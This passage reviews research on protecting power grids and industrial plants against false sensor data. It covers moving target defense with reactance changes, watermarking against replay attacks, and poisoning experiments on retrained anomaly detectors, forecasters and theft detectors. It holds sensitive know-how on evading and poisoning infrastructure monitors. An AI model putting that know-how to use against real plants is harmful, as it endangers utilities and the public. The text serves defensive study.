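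Another option is a model that is not trained on the plant's data. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests TimesFM, a general forecasting model trained on other data. TimesFM detected replayed readings at least as well as the methods it was compared with. False readings cannot corrupt such a model through retraining, but it still bases its forecasts on the plant's recent readings, which may be false.

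*Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (2020) proves that a monitor built from recorded plant data cannot detect any attack that occurs while the monitor is collecting its first records.

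## Moving target defense, 2012 to 2026

The attacks that Liu and colleagues described work only if the attacker has an accurate model of the grid. An operator can exploit this by changing the grid slightly, so that the attacker's model goes out of date. Researchers call this moving target defense, a name borrowed from computer network security, where defenders keep changing details such as machine addresses to make an intruder's information useless.

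Morrow, Heine and colleagues (2012) proposed the first version for power grids in *Topology Perturbation for Detecting Malicious Data Injection*. The operator makes a known change and checks whether readings elsewhere respond as expected. An unexpected response suggests bad or malicious data. The operator chooses the change unpredictably from a large "key space" of possible changes to keep attackers from preparing for it. Rahman, Al-Shaer and Bobba (2014), in *Moving target defense for hardening the security of the power system*, also varied which measurements the state estimator used, so an attacker would be unsure which readings had to agree.

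### How a change exposes false data

Operators can make these changes with D-FACTS devices (distributed flexible AC transmission system devices), which are light enough to hang from a power line. The devices adjust the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, on command from the control center. They are normally used to steer power away from congested lines, so a grid may already have them. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) gives the usual limit as 20% above or below a line's normal reactance. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (Xu, Jaimoukha and Teng, 2023) reports typical limits of 20% to 50%.

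In the linear model, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is

flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the voltage angles at the two ends and x is the line's reactance. In the matrix H, the row for this flow has 1/x in the column for bus i, −1/x in the column for bus j, and zeros elsewhere. Changing x therefore changes these two entries. It also changes the rows for the total power entering the grid at each end of the line. The result is a new matrix, H′.

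Suppose an attacker has learned H and plans to add false data of the form Hc, which would fit the old grid exactly. The operator sends encrypted commands to the devices and switches the estimator to H′. When the false data arrive, the estimator looks for a state that explains them under H′, and the residuals become

usual noise + (I − H′K′)Hc

where K′ = (H′ᵀWH′)⁻¹H′ᵀW is the matrix that converts readings into an estimate. The second term is the part of the false data that no state of the new grid could produce. If it is large enough, the residual test raises an alarm. Genuine readings still fit because the operator knows H′, so the false-alarm rate stays the same.

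However, the second term is zero if some other change of state, c′, would produce the same readings in the new grid (Hc = H′c′). The test still cannot detect such false data, and much of the later research is about minimizing the number of these cases.

### An example with four buses

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) illustrate the problem with a grid of four buses and four lines. They change the reactance of one line at a time by 20% and test two sets of false data fitted to the original grid. They leave out noise, so any residual above zero reveals an attack. Before any change, generation costs $11,500.

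| Line changed | Residual, first set of false data | Residual, second set | Generation cost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 0 | $11,626 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0 | $11,595 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.87 | $11,514 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.82 | $11,540 |

The cost for line 2 is recalculated here from the generators' outputs, because the published figure appears to have a missing digit.

Each change exposes one set of false data and misses the other. Changing a line can expose false data only if the false state alters the angle difference between the line's ends. The first set shifts three of the four angles equally, so the differences across lines 3 and 4 stay the same. The second shifts only the angle at a bus that lines 1 and 2 do not touch. An operator cannot know which false data to expect, so changing a single line is not enough.

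### False data that survive any change

Changing every line would not always be enough either. In *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019) call a defense complete if it exposes all false data fitted to the old grid. They proved that a complete defense requires at least twice as many lines as unknown voltage angles. With n unknown angles, the old and new grids each allow n independent patterns of readings. A complete defense needs all 2n patterns to be independent of one another, and the flows on l lines can vary in only l independent ways, so l must be at least 2n.

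Zhang and colleagues checked 41 test grids and found only three with at least twice as many lines (l) as unknown angles (n). In the others, at least 2n − l independent kinds of false data stay invisible, however many devices the operator installs. The standard 14-bus grid has 13 unknown angles and 20 lines, so at least 6 of the 13 kinds stay invisible. The 118-bus grid has 117 unknown angles and 186 lines, so at least 48 of the 117 kinds do.

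Every bus must also have at least one changed line, or an attacker can still falsify the angle there. No change can protect a bus with only one line. Its angle affects only the flow on that line, so whatever the line's reactance, some angle will match a false flow. The 14-bus grid contains such a bus.

Within these limits, the choice of lines matters more than the size of the changes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, with four buses and five lines, changing one pair of lines left one kind of false data undetectable, while changing another pair left two. When they added a sixth line, changing three well-chosen lines made all false data detectable. In the noise-free model, a complete defense also lets the operator calculate the exact error the attacker introduced, so the operator could repair the readings instead of discarding them.

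Zhang and colleagues do not consider completeness essential. In their example, a three-bus grid has too few lines for a complete defense, but the false data that would still go undetected depend on the exact sizes of the operator's changes. An attacker who didn't know those sizes would be very unlikely to find such data. This is a reasonable argument for incomplete schemes, but it doesn't apply to a bus with a single line, where the attacker doesn't need to know the change.

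### Detection rates and operating costs

Lakshminarayana and Yau measure a defense by the share of false-data examples that the test would detect with at least a given probability. Counting the invisible kinds of false data does not show how likely the rest are to cause an alarm, because with noisy meters they may leave a residual too small to notice.

To choose good changes without testing thousands of examples each time, they use the angle between the space of readings the old grid could produce and the space the new grid could produce. An angle of zero means the spaces are aligned, so the change exposes no attacks. This would happen if the operator raised every line's reactance by the same percentage. The larger the angle, the less useful the attacker's old information is.

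In simulations of the 14-bus grid, Lakshminarayana and Yau put devices on six lines and let each vary by up to 50%. They generated 1,000 random sets of false data that altered the readings by about 8% in total, and set the test to raise a false alarm once in 2,000 runs. At an angle of 0.44 radians, or about 25 degrees, 97% of the sets had more than a 95% chance of detection.

Lakshminarayana and Yau define their measure as the smallest angle between the two spaces, but Zhang and colleagues' bound implies that this angle is always zero in this grid, since some false data fit both versions. The reported values therefore probably describe the largest angle. The simulations show that they can still predict how often the test detects random false data, but a large value does not rule out an attack that the test would miss completely.

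Xu and colleagues instead designed changes for the worst case, aiming to guarantee a minimum detection rate against all unknown attacks when the meters are noisy. Most earlier designs had assumed no noise.

Better detection also costs more. Without the threat of an attack, the operator would set the lines to minimize generation costs, so changing those settings for defense usually raises costs. Lakshminarayana and Yau simulated a winter day using electricity demand from New York State. At 6 p.m., a defense that gave 80% of the false-data examples at least a 90% chance of detection raised generation costs by 0.96%. Increasing that share to 90% raised the extra cost to 2.31%. The defense cost less when demand was low, because the lines had spare capacity and the operator could leave the generators' outputs almost unchanged.

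Earlier researchers had been more optimistic about cost. According to Zhang and colleagues, Morrow's group found nearly 10,000 ways to change the 14-bus grid that kept power losses within 1%. But low-cost changes are often poor at exposing false data. Lakshminarayana and Yau tried 500 random changes that stayed within 2% of the optimal value, and fewer than 10% of them gave nine tenths of the false-data examples a 90% chance of detection.

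They compare the defense to insurance because the operator pays for it whether or not an attack occurs. A 1% or 2% increase in generation costs would be a lot for a large grid to pay, especially given Chu and colleagues' evidence that false data rarely lead to overloads. The defense might be easier to justify for a few hours at a time, or when there are other signs of an intruder.

### Attackers who notice the change

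The defense also depends on secrecy, which fades as the attacker watches new readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite a study in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to learn a 14-bus grid well enough to avoid detection. They assume useful readings arrive 5 to 10 seconds apart, estimate that learning would take a few hours, and suggest changing the grid every hour. An hour may be too long, because 500 sets of readings at 5-second intervals take only about 42 minutes. But successive readings in a real grid are often nearly identical, so an attacker would probably need more of them.

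A cautious attacker might also check whether the grid has changed before attacking. *Hidden Moving Target Defense in Smart Grids* (Tian, Tan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is easy. An attacker who can read the meters can run the same kind of residual test as the operator, using the old H. If genuine readings no longer fit the old H, the attacker can postpone the attack until they have learned the new grid configuration.

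Tian and colleagues proposed a hidden version of the defense, which changes the lines' reactances but keeps the power flow on every line the same. The readings still fit the old model, so the attacker sees no reason to wait. Higgins, Teng and Parisini (2021) describe growing interest in such designs as attackers become more capable.

Hiding the change restricts which reactance changes the operator can make. In the linear model, the angle differences around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, and each difference equals the line's flow multiplied by its reactance. If the flows stay fixed, the changes in reactance, each multiplied by its line's flow, must also add up to zero around every loop. The 14-bus grid has seven independent loops, so the operator must satisfy seven such conditions using only the lines that have devices. Tian and colleagues therefore had to work out when a hidden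 change is possible.

Hiding the change also reduces protection. For the change to be hidden, the genuine readings must fit both the old grid and the new one. A complete defense requires that only all-zero readings fit both. In the noise-free linear model, a hidden defense can therefore never be complete, even in a grid with enough lines for a complete defense. An operator has to decide whether it is more useful to catch an attacker who doesn't notice the change or to deter one who does. A visible change that makes an attacker wait still prevents false data during the wait.

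### Watermarking

Most factories and waterworks cannot change the laws that govern their processes the way a grid operator can adjust a power line, but they can vary the commands they send. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 as a way to detect replay attacks, in which an intruder records normal sensor readings and plays them back while interfering with the plant. The recorded readings are genuine, so they can pass a test that checks only for abnormal values.

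In watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to each command. For example, it might run a pump slightly faster or slower than necessary, in a pattern that only the operator knows. A model of the plant predicts how the water level should respond. If an attacker replays an old recording of the sensor, the readings show the response to an earlier pattern and differ from the prediction. A test that adds up the squares of these differences, called residuals, over time can detect the replay.

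The signal makes control slightly worse because it always keeps the pump a little away from its best speed. A stronger signal reveals a replay sooner but disturbs the process more. The operator must also keep the signal secret, since it offers no protection against the all-knowing attacker in Pasqualetti and colleagues' proofs.

Watermarking shows that a sensor is responding to the process now, but not that its readings are accurate. A level sensor that always reads two centimeters low would still follow the pump's variations. Watermarking could therefore help a plant that retrains on its own data keep recorded or invented readings out of the training set, but it would be much less useful against a small, steady error added to live readings.

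In *PAVED*, Culler, Davis and Sahu apply a similar principle to power grids. They use deliberate disturbances to verify sensors and consider false data that fit the grid's full nonlinear equations.

### Neural detectors on a changing grid

Some researchers have trained neural networks to recognize false data that pass the residual test, but attackers can disguise the data further so that the network classifies them as normal. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) studies how to stop this evasion by changing both the grid and the detector.

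They start with one network, trained on 5,000 normal sets of readings and 5,000 falsified ones. They make ten variants of it by randomly altering its internal parameters and retraining each on different examples. Some variants also train on disguised false data, which makes them harder to fool but takes longer. The ten variants then vote, because disguised data that fool one may not fool the others. The operator replaces the whole group at regular intervals.

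The table shows their results for the 14-bus grid, where the attacker knows the original network and the old grid. The size of a grid change is the angle described earlier, in radians.

| Defense | Disguised false data detected | Preparation time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six trained on disguised data; no grid change | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | none |
| Grid change of 0.4, residual test only | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
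| Grid change of 0.4, one retrained network | over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Grid change of 0.35, ten networks | over 99% | 1,092 seconds | 0.96% |
| Grid change of 0.15, ten networks, one trained on disguised data | over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

The last row is the main result. Combined with the ten networks, a small grid change did as well as a much larger one at about a sixteenth of the cost. With the residual test alone, a change that small exposed only 9% of the disguised false data on the 14-bus grid and 2% on the 30-bus grid.

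Chen and colleagues also tested four fixed defenses, including networks trained once on disguised data. None detected any disguised data from an attacker who could keep studying the current detector. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the attacker's information was out of date in the tests of the combined defense. But the defense is designed to make that information out of date, so the comparison is fair if operators can change the grid and the networks faster than attackers can learn them.

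The experiments used simulated readings, with demand at each bus varying independently by up to 20%. Chen and colleagues list data outliers, communication delays and tests on large real grids among the remaining problems.

### Varying the changes against an attacker who learns

Most designs calculate the best change for the current conditions. If conditions on Tuesday resemble those on Monday, the operator will make nearly the same change again, and an attacker who has kept Monday's readings may already know the result. Xiao and Weng (October 2026) address this in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* by generating several good changes and choosing among them.

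Xiao and Weng use three diffusion models, which learn to produce examples by gradually removing noise from random starting points. The first model selects the lines to change, the second sets the size of each change, and the third adjusts the changes so that they work together. To get training data, they ran Lakshminarayana and Yau's method repeatedly from random starting points until they had 100 different workable plans for each of 700 operating conditions. They gave more weight to plans that combined good detection with low cost.

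The table compares the new method with the older one it builds on. Both used devices on about a fifth of the lines, and the residual test had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test grid | Method | False data detected | Extra generation cost per hour | Time to produce a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | Lakshminarayana and Yau | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 seconds |
| 118 buses | Xiao and Weng | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.59 seconds |
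| 300 buses | Lakshminarayana and Yau | 94.1% | $18,600 | 96.4 seconds |
| 300 buses | Xiao and Weng | 97.3% | $5,400 | 1.43 seconds |

The new method produced unworkable plans more often than the older one (5.7% versus 2.3% on the 118-bus grid). The average costs exclude these plans, and an operator would have to screen for them. Having several plans also helps when devices are busy with their ordinary work. With about 20% of the devices unavailable, at least one of the new method's five plans was usable in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% for the older method's single plan.

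Xiao and Weng then simulated an attacker who collected readings from the changing grid and trained an autoencoder on them to imitate normal data. Detection fell under every strategy as the attacker collected more readings, and it fell fastest when the operator used the older method. Always choosing the highest-rated of the five plans slowed the decline, and choosing at random slowed it considerably more. Random choice makes the sequence of plans harder to learn, but it means the operator sometimes uses a lower-rated plan. Xiao and Weng leave attackers who recognize recurring plans to future work.

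*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, October 2026) shuffles the sensors' identities instead of altering the lines. It swaps the labels on measurements at the point where a local computer collects them from phasor units and forwards them to the control center, so an attacker who tries to falsify one sensor often alters another. The control center restores the order with a secret key or by matching the measurements to a model's predictions. Every three seconds, a learned controller chooses how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore their order.

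On the 14-bus grid without shuffling, 31% of the false readings reached their intended sensors undetected. Shuffling every sensor, with 60% restored by key and 40% by prediction, reduced this to 1.3%. When the system shuffled only 20% of the sensors and relied only on the key to restore them, 46% of the false readings from an attacker who had the key succeeded, more than with no defense.

Haider and colleagues also trained an attacker that could see some of the defense's latest settings. No more than 2.6% of its false readings went undetected on any of the three test grids, but the attacker made the recovered readings much less accurate. On the 57-bus grid, their average error at the targeted sensors rose from 32% to 58%. In a hardware test with one physical phasor unit and 18 virtual ones, the defense neutralized 290 of 342 attacked sets of measurements.

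The larger errors matter for models that later train on the data. An attack can fail to deceive the operator as intended and still leave wrong values in the historian. When too many sensors are suspect, the control center in this design also blends the recovered readings with its own predictions. If the historian stored those blended values without marking them, a later model could train partly on an earlier model's predictions.

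### Effects on retrained models

A deliberate grid change is a sudden form of drift for a learned detector. The relations it learned between readings no longer hold, so the detector may raise false alarms or miss attacks until it has retrained. But unlike with other drift, the operator knows exactly when the change happened and how large it was. If the historian stores the line settings with each reading, engineers can separate data from different versions of the grid and check each reading against the right H.

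Frequent changes leave little time to collect new training data. A grid that changes hourly and produces one set of readings every 5 seconds provides 720 sets between changes. Chen and colleagues trained each network on 5,000 normal sets, which would take about seven hours to collect. To avoid this delay, they use simulated readings to prepare the next group of networks before the grid changes. They also suggest a training method that lets a network adapt to a new version of the grid from a few examples.

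Training on simulated readings has a security benefit that Chen and colleagues did not set out to test. An attacker who falsifies a meter cannot alter simulated readings. But the simulator needs realistic information about demand and equipment, and if that comes from the historian, false readings could affect the simulator indirectly.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies tests poisoning. Chen and colleagues test evasion of networks that have already been trained. Xiao and Weng, like Haider and colleagues, test false readings sent to a state estimator. Their detection rates therefore do not show how well the defenses would protect a detector that retrains on plant data.

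The underlying method should help in some cases. If an attacker has been feeding the same false state into the historian for weeks and the operator then changes the grid, the false readings may stop fitting and raise an alarm. The operator would then have a reason to distrust the earlier records, which a residual test on the archive alone could not provide. This would not work for a bus with a single line. It would also fail if the attacker noticed the change and stopped in time, because the new readings would be genuine while the false ones remained in the training data.

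## Poisoning experiments on retrained industrial detectors, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, researchers knew which false readings a fixed model of a power grid cannot detect, and how gradual changes in data can mislead a simple detector that learns online. In February 2020, Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University in Israel became the first to test whether false sensor readings could teach a plant's neural detector to ignore an attack. They found that the detector resisted the poisoning. That December, they and Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari found that the poisoning usually succeeded.

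### The detector, the attacker and the recordings

Both studies used a small autoencoder that reproduces a short window of consecutive readings from a few related instruments, such as a tank's level sensor, inflow meter and pump. The researchers scaled the readings so that each sensor's normal range had a width of 1, and usually set the alarm threshold at 0.2. At that threshold, if a tank's level normally varies by one meter, the model's reproduction must be off by more than 20 centimeters to trigger an alarm.

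The attacker controlled one sensor and, as described earlier, knew everything about the detector, which retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. The researchers used two programs to search for false readings that could poison the detector. They counted the results in "samples", each a long stretch of readings, not a single value. In tests on artificial signals, one sample was a tenth as long as the original training data.

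The main test data came from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators, read once per second, during seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

### Why the verdict changed

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings and tried to hide them with poisoning. They could not hide any at full size. They could hide four after making the attacks smaller, but one of these was too small to raise an alarm even without poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. They concluded that detectors based on a plant's physics "cannot easily be manipulated."

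In the December study, Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the same attacks, all on tank-level sensors. They could hide all seven with every window length they tried, from 2 to 30 time steps, although a stricter alarm threshold could stop one of them.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 10 | 7 |
| Source of the false readings | Recorded during the attacks | Similar changes applied to normal recordings |
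| Size of the false change | Often far outside the sensor's normal range | At most the width of the normal range |
| Highest normal reading after scaling | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signals in the model | 2, or 4 in some tests | 3 or 4 |
| Attacks hidden at full size | None | All 7 |

The size of the false readings is probably the most important difference. In the recorded attacks, one level sensor reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1, and a flow sensor was off by more than 20 times the width of its normal range. The December study left out the flow-sensor attacks and limited the changes to the tank levels.

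The researchers made these changes because the public recordings contain the falsified values but not what the sensors would have read without an attack. They tried to reconstruct the true values, decided the results were too imprecise, and simulated the attacks on normal data instead. This made the experiment cleaner, but it also means that the December study hid only milder versions of the attacks that the February study had failed to hide.

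Scaling may also have contributed. Both papers cite the same earlier design for the network, and the December paper states that its output cannot go above 1. If the February network had the same limit, it could not reproduce a reading above the normal maximum, however long it trained on false data. The December study scaled normal readings to between −0.5 and 0.5, so its network could learn honest drift beyond that range, but also poisoned readings. In February's tests on artificial signals, the researchers could not hide any sizable attack that pushed a signal above its normal peak but could hide some that stayed within its usual range, which fits this explanation.

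For two of the attacks, the December model used the same four signals that had stopped poisoning in February, yet the attacks succeeded with one or two samples when the window was short. The number of signals therefore does not explain the change. Adding related instruments may still help, but these results do not show that it is enough to stop poisoning.

The two studies suggest that a neural detector can resist learning to accept readings far outside its training data, especially if its design limits its output. It is much more vulnerable to false readings that are individually plausible but wrong for the current state of the plant. An attacker would also prefer these readings, since a simple range check would catch extreme ones.

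### Lower thresholds, longer windows and paired detectors

The December study also tested three defenses. The simplest was a lower alarm threshold, which forces the attacker to move in smaller steps and makes the final attack harder to hide. For one attack on a tank-level sensor, lowering the threshold increased the number of samples the attacker needed, until the poisoning failed altogether. With their usual detection method, Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold to 0.05 on the SWaT data without false alarms. Some of the vulnerability they found came from using their standard setting of 0.2, which was four times higher than necessary.

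A plant might not be able to keep a threshold that low for long, because drift pushed most of the SWaT detectors described earlier past thresholds they had rarely exceeded in training.

Longer windows also made poisoning harder because each reading appears in many overlapping windows, and a false value has to be consistent with more of the readings before and after it. When the window grew from 2 to 30 steps, the number of samples needed rose from one to 15 for one attack and from one to 32 for another, while a third attack needed only five at 30 steps.

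The cost in accuracy was small. Kravchik and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On all the SWaT attacks, the average F1 score fell from 0.846 with a window of one step to 0.824 with a window of 40 steps. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches 80% of attacks and is right in 90% of its alarms scores about 0.85.

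Neither defense often stopped a determined attacker. The paper reports that many attacks failed at a threshold of 0.1, but it counts the two search programs separately, and an attacker could use whichever worked. If either program's success counts, the stricter threshold stopped only one of the three attacks tested with it, and only when the window was at least 10 steps long. The other defended cases took longer to poison, which is useful if someone is likely to notice in the meantime.

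The third defense ran two detectors, one with a window of 2 steps and the other with a window of 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. The attacker then had to mislead both with the same false readings.

| Detector | Samples needed, smaller attack | Samples needed, larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short window only | 5 | 8 |
| Long window only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 62 |

Sixty-two samples are more than six times the original training data. If the same ratio held in a plant that trained on one month of data, the attacker would have to falsify a sensor's readings for over six months without anyone noticing. But the researchers tested the pair only on artificial signals and with only one of their search programs, so the result is promising but not yet established.

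With unlimited time, Kravchik and colleagues could make the detector accept any attack that its capped output allowed. By contrast, in the averaging detector that Kloft and Laskov analyzed, an attacker with a fixed share of the data can move the average only a limited distance. Kravchik and colleagues expect drift to undo much of a very slow attack and operators to notice a long one, but they tested neither expectation.

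### A simulated plant that reacts

A working plant, unlike recorded data, responds to a false reading. If a sensor reports too much flow, a controller closes a valve, which changes the readings of other instruments that the detector also monitors. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, studied this effect in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a standard test. The simulation has 41 measurements, 12 adjustable inputs and 20 controllers, and it shuts down automatically if pressure, temperature or liquid levels become unsafe.

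The attacker again controlled one sensor and aimed to force a shutdown in a different part of the plant without setting off an alarm first. This was difficult even before poisoning. The controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones triggered an immediate and obvious shutdown. The same false readings could cause a shutdown at one moment and have no lasting effect at another.

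Poisoning also meant that the controllers' reactions to the false readings could raise an alarm, and it made the plant more likely to shut down before the attacker was ready. The researchers therefore had to build two extra models for each attack, one to predict how the other instruments would respond and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. They evaluated the shutdown models on about 500 to 19,500 simulated cases per attack. One of their two search programs was too unpredictable to use on the running simulation.

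With these additions, they succeeded in all four attacks they tried.

| Attack | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms in the second attack came just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator.

The study shows that active control does not make a detector immune to poisoning, but the attacks depended on unlimited practice on an exact copy of the plant. Few intruders would have such a copy, and trial and error on the real plant would probably cause alarms or an early shutdown. Results from recorded data therefore probably make poisoning look easier than it would be in operation. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues reach a similar view and recommend testing such attacks on systems that react to them.

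They repeated the recorded-data experiments on WADI, a dataset from a physical water testbed, and BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water distribution network. They chose one attack from each dataset, and at least one search program could hide it at every window length from 2 to 30 steps. The SWaT results are therefore less likely to have come from a peculiarity of one testbed, although all three datasets concern water.

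### When the attacker has the wrong model

Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows the exact detector. The 2022 study also used artificial signals to measure what happens when this knowledge is wrong.

Keeping the training procedure secret gave little protection. The researchers prepared false data for a detector trained by one standard method and tried it on detectors trained by two others. According to the paper's text, 40% of the successful cases carried over to one of the other methods and 28% to the second. But the detailed results list only 16 successes for the original detector, half the number used to calculate those percentages. Of these 16, 13 (81%) carried over to the first method and 9 (56%) to the second.

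Keeping the window length secret also gave weak protection against false data prepared for a short window, which usually worked on a detector with a longer one, although data prepared for a long window usually failed on a detector with a shorter one. These tests probably overstate the attacker's chances because they added all the false data at once, without checking whether the detector would have rejected any of it first.

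A convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns in the readings, did much better. The researchers trained it on false data prepared for an autoencoder, and none of the 70 combinations of settings they tried hid the attack. The false data reduced the convolutional network's residual by about as much as the autoencoder's, but the residual started too high for that reduction to bring it below the threshold.

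This suggests pairing detectors that differ in type, not just in window length. None of these studies tested such a pair, however, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could prepare false data for both.

### Contaminated archives

Attack records can enter an archive by mistake, so poisoning can happen without a retraining loop or a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues studied this in August 2026. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT data that was supposed to contain only normal operation, after adding known attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the normal data. They chose these records either at random or for their closeness to the average normal reading. In a third version, they instead added small random errors to some of the normal records.

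The table gives each detector's score with clean training data and its lowest average score under any of these conditions. Each lowest score is the clean score minus the largest published drop.

| Detector | F1, clean | Attack data missed, clean | Lowest F1, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.216 |
| Angle-based | 0.874 | 20% | 0.200 |
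| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.848 | 23% | 0.200 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 31% | 0.768 |
| Histogram-based | 0.771 | 34% | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based | 0.754 | 39% | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.733 |
| Robust covariance | 0.726 | 32% | 0.600 |

The most accurate detector on clean data was an LSTM autoencoder, which uses a network with a form of memory to reproduce sequences of 30 readings. With 1% of randomly chosen attack records in its training data, its score fell to about 0.44. The ordinary autoencoder's score declined more gradually and was lowest at 10%.

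Three detectors that compare each reading with similar training records did worst. The nearest-neighbor detector, for example, measures the distance to the fifth-closest training record. If the training data contain records of an attack, later readings from that attack have close neighbors and look normal. About 12% of the test readings for this detector came from attacks, so raising an alarm on every reading would score about 0.22. The lowest score for each of the three detectors was no higher than that.

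Four simpler detectors lost at most 0.068. They describe the data as a whole, so a small number of attack records changes them little. They also trained in 1.5 to 17 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the LSTM autoencoder. But they missed between 29% and 42% of the attack data even when trained on clean data. A plant that chose one for its robustness would accept more missed attacks every day to protect against contamination that might never occur.

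The test design probably exaggerated some of the losses. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recordings at random, so a training record and a test record could come from the same attack, only moments apart. This would particularly hurt detectors that rely on close neighbors. They split the LSTM autoencoder's data differently, and some of the attack records added to its training data may also have appeared in its test data. The results therefore show how well detectors recognize an attack after learning part of it as normal, and are weaker evidence about attacks that the contaminated data did not contain.

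The test was lenient in other respects. After each round of training, the researchers reset the alarm threshold using clean data with correctly labeled attacks, which a plant with a contaminated archive might not have. They tested contamination of up to 10%, well below the share the Norwegian utility's faulty measurements could have reached. All the data also came from one testbed.

The contamination was also not designed to defeat a particular detector. Principal component analysis did well against it, but Rubinstein and colleagues had already weakened that method considerably with network traffic designed to exploit it. The good result therefore shows a useful robustness to careless record-keeping, but not necessarily to an attacker.

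The random errors had almost no effect on any detector, but small errors in both directions tend to cancel out in training. The result may not hold for errors that all point the same way, such as those from a sensor that always reads two centimeters low, as in the earlier tank example. Ozbek and colleagues did not test errors of that kind.

Finally, each model in this benchmark was trained only once. A retraining loop that rejected any data the previous detector flagged would have removed many of these attack records before they reached the training set. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about badly assembled archives than about stealthy poisoning.

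### Forecasts and electricity meters

Poisoning affects a load forecaster more directly than a detector, because there is no alarm to evade and errors in the forecaster's historical data lead to errors in its forecasts. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) studied this in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, before the work on industrial detectors began. The four common types of model they compared all became less accurate as the falsification increased.

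The harm depends on whether the false records are too high or too low. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) notes that inflated records lead a utility to overestimate demand, which can be expensive, and it uses reduced records to represent an attempt to cause blackouts. Its tests raise or lower a random share of past values by a set percentage. This reasonably tests how much bad data a forecaster can tolerate, but values changed at random are easier to detect than false readings that are consistent with each other.

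*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review, reports that one group made forecasts worse by altering past demand, past temperatures or both, even with detectors in place. A utility that secured its own meters could therefore still train on false weather data. The review also discusses federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. This limits each participant's influence but gives attackers more places to interfere, since participants can send false model updates as well as false readings.

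Electricity theft detectors can be poisoned unintentionally. If a utility has not caught a customer who underreports consumption, it will use that customer's readings as examples of honest behavior. In *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* (2021), Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues simulated this with half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes. They labeled simulated thefts as honest for 10%, 20% or 30% of customers, and detection rates fell by up to 17%.

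Detectors trained on all customers together held up somewhat better than those trained on one customer each, perhaps because honest customers diluted the false examples. The performance of a combination of three neural networks, each passing its output to the next, fell by only 1% to 3%. With clean data, it caught 95.2% of thefts with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. The thefts followed six fixed formulas, so the test does not show how the combination would handle a thief who adapted to it. Takiddin, Ismail and a partly different group later studied detectors of false data injection on the grid itself. *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning* (2023) raises the same objection, that most such detectors assume correctly labeled training data.

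Poisoning can also affect the alarm threshold if the detector learns it from data. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022), in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a detector that monitors the combined consumption of 200 houses and learns upper and lower limits from past residuals. False readings during training widen these limits, so residuals from later false readings can stay within them and avoid detection. Kloft and Laskov had avoided this problem by assuming a fixed threshold.

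As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose changing how the detector weighs errors when it learns the limits. With squared errors, a residual of 10 counts 100 times as much as a residual of 1, so a few extreme values can move a limit a long way. The standard Cauchy loss grows much more slowly, and the same residual counts only about 7 times as much. In their tests, the Cauchy loss performed better than squared errors, absolute errors and another common robust alternative. It helps most when false values are extreme. An attacker who kept every false residual small would lose little influence under the Cauchy loss, but would need many more of them to move the limits.

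Researchers have extended this work from detectors and forecasters to the controllers that run equipment. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) considers an attacker who falsifies sensor readings while engineers are collecting plant data to design a controller directly from them. The controller may then be wrong from the start, even if the detector that later monitors the plant works perfectly.

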